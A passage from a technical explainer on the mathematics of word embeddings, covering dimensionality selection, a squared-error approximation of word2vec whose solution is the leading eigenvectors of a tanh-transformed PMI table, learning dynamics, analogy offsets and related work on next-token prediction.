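r − d + 2σ²(n − r) · (1/λ₁² + … + 1/λ_d²).

The term r − d is the lost signal, or bias, and each new dimension lowers it by 1. The rest is variance, which arises because noise tilts the eigenvectors towards directions that contain no signal. Eigenvectors with small eigenvalues tilt the most, so a new dimension is worth adding only if its eigenvalue exceeds σ√(2(n − r)).

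With 10,000 words, σ = 1 and a small r, that threshold is about 141. An attribute that splits the vocabulary in half, with the eigenvalue of 5,500 calculated earlier, adds only 0.0007 to the variance. The attribute carried by 100 words had an eigenvalue of 55, for which the formula gives 6.6. This is too high, because one direction can add at most 2, but even 2 is more than the gain of 1. A larger corpus lowers σ and therefore the threshold, so the eigenvalues of rarer attributes can exceed it.

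Skip-gram scales each eigenvector by √λ, so directions with a small eigenvalue λ contribute little, and including too many of them hurts performance less. Yin and Shen found that skip-gram vectors kept 80–90% of their best performance on analogies and word similarity even with 10,000 dimensions.

To predict the best number of dimensions, they split the corpus in half, estimated σ from the difference between the two tables, and subtracted 2σ√n from each measured singular value to estimate the true one. These are the results for text8. The third column gives the dimensions whose excess loss is at most 5% of that of a one-dimensional embedding:

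| Vectors | Predicted best d | 5% range | Best on WordSim353 | Best on MTurk771 | Best on Google analogies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip-gram | 129 | 67–218 | 56 | 102 | 220 |
| GloVe | 719 | 290–1,286 | 220 | 860 | 560 |

Yin and Shen count this as agreement. *Word2vec Skip-gram Dimensionality Selection via Sequential Normalized Maximum Likelihood* (2020) objects that the number of dimensions predicted for skip-gram is not the best choice on any of the three tests, and that the calculation is too large for a corpus like Wikipedia. The first objection is fair, but the loss changes so slowly near its minimum that the theory can only give a broad range. The assumption of equal noise in every cell is also unrealistic, since PMI is noisier for rare pairs.

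Yin and Shen's loss has a deeper limitation for analogies because it measures how faithfully the vectors reproduce the true table. It penalizes discarding any eigenvector of that table, but in the royal example, discarding one of them makes the offsets parallel. The loss would also have a minimum for a table that contained no analogies.

### An approximation with a known solution

Yin and Shen treat skip-gram as a truncated factorization of PMI, although SGNS and SVD produce different vectors. Karkada, working with James Simon, Yasaman Bahri and Michael DeWeese, found a close variant of word2vec for which we can calculate the best vectors in any number of dimensions.

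In word2vec, a real pair with inner product x contributes log(1 + e⁻ˣ) to the loss. Near x = 0 this is approximately log 2 − x/2 + x²/8. A fake pair contributes the same with the sign of x reversed. Doubling both expressions and dropping the constant leaves x²/4 − x for a real pair and x²/4 + x for a fake one. If the real examples of a word pair have total weight A and the fake ones B, their combined loss is

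A(x²/4 − x) + B(x²/4 + x) = ¼(A + B)(x − M*)² + a constant,

where M* = 2(A − B)/(A + B). The approximate loss is thus a squared error, and M* is its target. With one fake pair for each real one, A/B is the ratio R = p(w, χ)/(p(w)p(χ)), and

M*(w, χ) = 2(R − 1)/(R + 1) = 2 tanh(PMI(w, χ)/2).

For words that occur together about as often as chance predicts, M* is almost the same as PMI. Further out it levels off at 2 and −2, as some pairs from the small Wikipedia table show:

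| Pair | R | PMI | M* |
|---|---|---|---|
| cherry, pie | 20.8 | 3.04 | 1.82 |
| information, data | 1.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| cherry, computer | 0.0096 | −4.64 | −1.96 |
| strawberry, computer | 0 | −∞ | −2 |

Empty cells, which have no finite PMI, now have an ordinary value.

If the weight A + B varies arbitrarily from pair to pair, finding the best low-rank fit is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. Karkada makes the weight the same for every pair by multiplying each pair's examples by 1/(p(w, χ) + p(w)p(χ)). The problem then becomes ordinary least squares, and the best vectors are the d leading eigenvectors of M*, each scaled by √λ, where λ is its eigenvalue.

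This reweighting moves in the same direction as some of word2vec's own adjustments, such as discarding many occurrences of frequent words. The solution also requires each word's context vector to equal its word vector, so it can't use negative eigenvalues. With 10,000 words, M* had 4,795 non-negative eigenvalues, far more than the 200 dimensions could use. Separate context vectors could still use large negative eigenvalues, a case the solution does not cover.

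Replacing PMI with M* has a cost for analogies. The ratio condition makes differences between PMI rows exactly equal, but the tanh function bends them. We can see how much by factorizing each kind of table for the four royal words:

| Table | Eigenvalue of each attribute | Eigenvalue of the product | Angle between offsets, attributes only | Angle with the product included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ratios | 2 | 1 | 0° | 71° |
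| M* | 1.97 | 0.14 | 0° | 30° |
| PMI | 2.20 | 0 | 0° | 0° |

With M*, the product again has a small eigenvalue. The parallelogram is still exact if the number of dimensions is low enough to exclude that eigenvalue.

### Eigenvectors learned one after another

Karkada also calculated how the vectors change during training. Let y be the sum, over all words, of the squared coordinates along one eigenvector. In suitable units of time,

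dy/dt = y(λ − y).

While y is small, it grows roughly as e^(λt), and it levels off at λ. Starting from y₀, it reaches half its final value after a time of about log(λ/y₀)/λ. Suppose two eigenvectors have eigenvalues of 100 and 50, and both start at y₀ = 0.01. The stronger one gets halfway after 0.092 units of time. By then the weaker one has reached only 1, or 2% of its final value, and it gets halfway at 0.17 units. Smaller starting values separate the two steps more sharply.

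This calculation assumes that the vectors already point along the leading eigenvectors. Karkada shows that random starting vectors line up with them while still very short, if the initial weights are close to zero. The argument drops terms that should become negligible and is not a complete proof. It also replaces the usual updates from small batches of text with a smooth average over the whole corpus.

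Neither simplification seems to matter much in practice. In experiments with ordinary batches and word2vec's usual starting weights, the approximate model followed the predicted curves closely. Real word2vec learned in similar steps, though its directions mixed somewhat. In a separate test on 41 million words of American English and news text, the difference between the two came mostly from reweighting the pairs, which made the steps distinct. Replacing the loss with its approximation hardly changed the curves.

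Stopping training early has nearly the same effect as using fewer dimensions. In the four-word example with M*, each attribute initially grows at a rate of 1.97, while their product grows at 0.14. For a long time, the vectors encode royal and female but hardly any of the product, so the two offsets are almost parallel. With more training and a spare dimension, the angle between them grows to 30 degrees.

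### Comparison with word2vec on Wikipedia

The main experiment used 2 billion words of Wikipedia, a vocabulary of the 10,000 most common words, 200 dimensions and one negative sample per real pair. The small vocabulary covered 53% of the Google analogies. Karkada compared trained vectors with direct least-squares factorizations:

| Vectors | Google analogies, % correct | MEN (rank correlation) | WordSim353 (rank correlation) |
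|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 68.0 | 0.744 | 0.698 |
| Approximate loss, trained | 65.1 | 0.755 | 0.682 |
| M*, factorized | 66.3 | 0.755 | 0.683 |
| PPMI, factorized | 50.6 | 0.740 | 0.690 |
| PMI, factorized | 8.4 | 0.448 | 0.221 |

The directions in word2vec and the approximate model also matched. In both, the leading directions corresponded to biography, government and geography, and later ones to war and Britain. By about the hundredth, the directions no longer had a recognisable topic. The directions from PPMI matched those of word2vec less closely.

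This fills the main gap in the 2014 argument. Levy and Goldberg identified the values the inner products would take with unlimited dimensions, but not the compromise word2vec reaches with 200. To a good approximation, that compromise is given by the leading eigenvectors of M*. Karkada attributes the failure of SVD on PMI to its order of operations, since it starts from the unlimited optimum and then cuts down to d dimensions. The word2vec loss is very flat around that optimum, so training ends far from it.

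The 8.4% for PMI should not count against PMI itself, because least squares mostly reduces the error on the huge negative values of pairs that rarely or never occur together. When Allen and colleagues put −1 in the empty cells, vectors fitted to PMI solved more analogies than SGNS did on text8. M* probably does better largely because all its cells stay within bounds.

Levy and Goldberg conjectured that SGNS beats SVD on analogies because it fits frequent pairs more closely. But an unweighted factorization of M* came within two points of word2vec, so giving frequent pairs more weight seems to make little difference on this test. The match might be worse with more negative samples, because the approximation is most accurate near zero and the shift by log k moves word2vec's targets away from zero.

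### Offsets as the dimensions increase

Karkada knew the vectors in advance and could therefore follow the offsets of each relation as eigenvectors were added. For each relation, the test takes about 30 word pairs and makes a table of the inner products between all their offsets. If the offsets are parallel, the table has one large eigenvalue, and if they are unrelated, its eigenvalues are spread out. The largest eigenvalue divided by the average non-zero eigenvalue gives a signal-to-noise ratio.

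Every relation had one eigenvalue far above the rest, and the others followed the distribution expected of random vectors. The large eigenvalue corresponded almost entirely to the average offset. This agrees with the earlier description of offsets as a shared direction plus a large remainder. A few leading eigenvectors contribute most of the shared direction. For pairs like *went* and *going*, many of these eigenvectors relate to history or change over time.

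As dimensions were added, the signal-to-noise ratio rose and then fell. Some of the rise is built into the measure, which can't exceed the number of dimensions. The ratio fell because, once the vectors include the eigenvectors that a relation depends on, further ones mostly add differences between individual word pairs. The corpus had 2 billion words and the vocabulary included only common ones, so much of this "noise" is probably real information about particular words, which a larger corpus would not remove.

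Analogy accuracy often stayed high even as added dimensions sharply reduced the cosine between a* − a + b and the correct word, because the competing words moved away as well. *Tokyo* can remain the nearest word to *Japan* + *Paris* − *France* even as its distance from that point grows. This explains how accuracy on Wikipedia can level off, as it did for the logarithm of the ratios in the attribute study, instead of declining. It also means that the number of dimensions with the highest test accuracy may not produce the most parallel offsets. Still, relations with a higher peak signal-to-noise ratio generally had higher accuracy.

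### Next-token prediction

The factorization picture applies only partly to language models, which predict each token (a word or word fragment) from all the text before it. The table then needs a column for every preceding passage, not just for every neighbouring word. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, argue that after very long training the vectors are organised by the singular vectors of a table that records only whether a token ever follows a passage, with each column's average subtracted. That table leaves out the probability ratios that the theories of word analogies rely on. The components with the largest singular values are again learned first, but this is proved for squared error, not the usual training loss. The analysis also gives each passage a freely adjustable vector and assumes at least as many dimensions as tokens in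 the vocabulary, which real models rarely have. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, solve a simple linear network with two yes-or-no attributes. The cosine between its offsets follows the formula used above for the royal words, with eigenvalues that change during training. If the attribute outweighs the product in the data and the initial weights are small, the cosine gets close to 1, then falls to a final level that depends on both the inputs and the targets. The next token in a text is one draw from many possibilities, so the targets are noisy and the final level can be well below 1, unless the inputs have a clear enough structure to compensate. Yang and colleagues also predict that nonlinear steps make offsets less parallel. When they removed one such step from the language model Gemma 4, offsets between translated words, such as *man* and *hombre*,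 became more parallel in all 18 sets they tested. That supports the prediction, but the experiment used a finished model, so it did not test whether offsets in a language model first align and then become less parallel during training.
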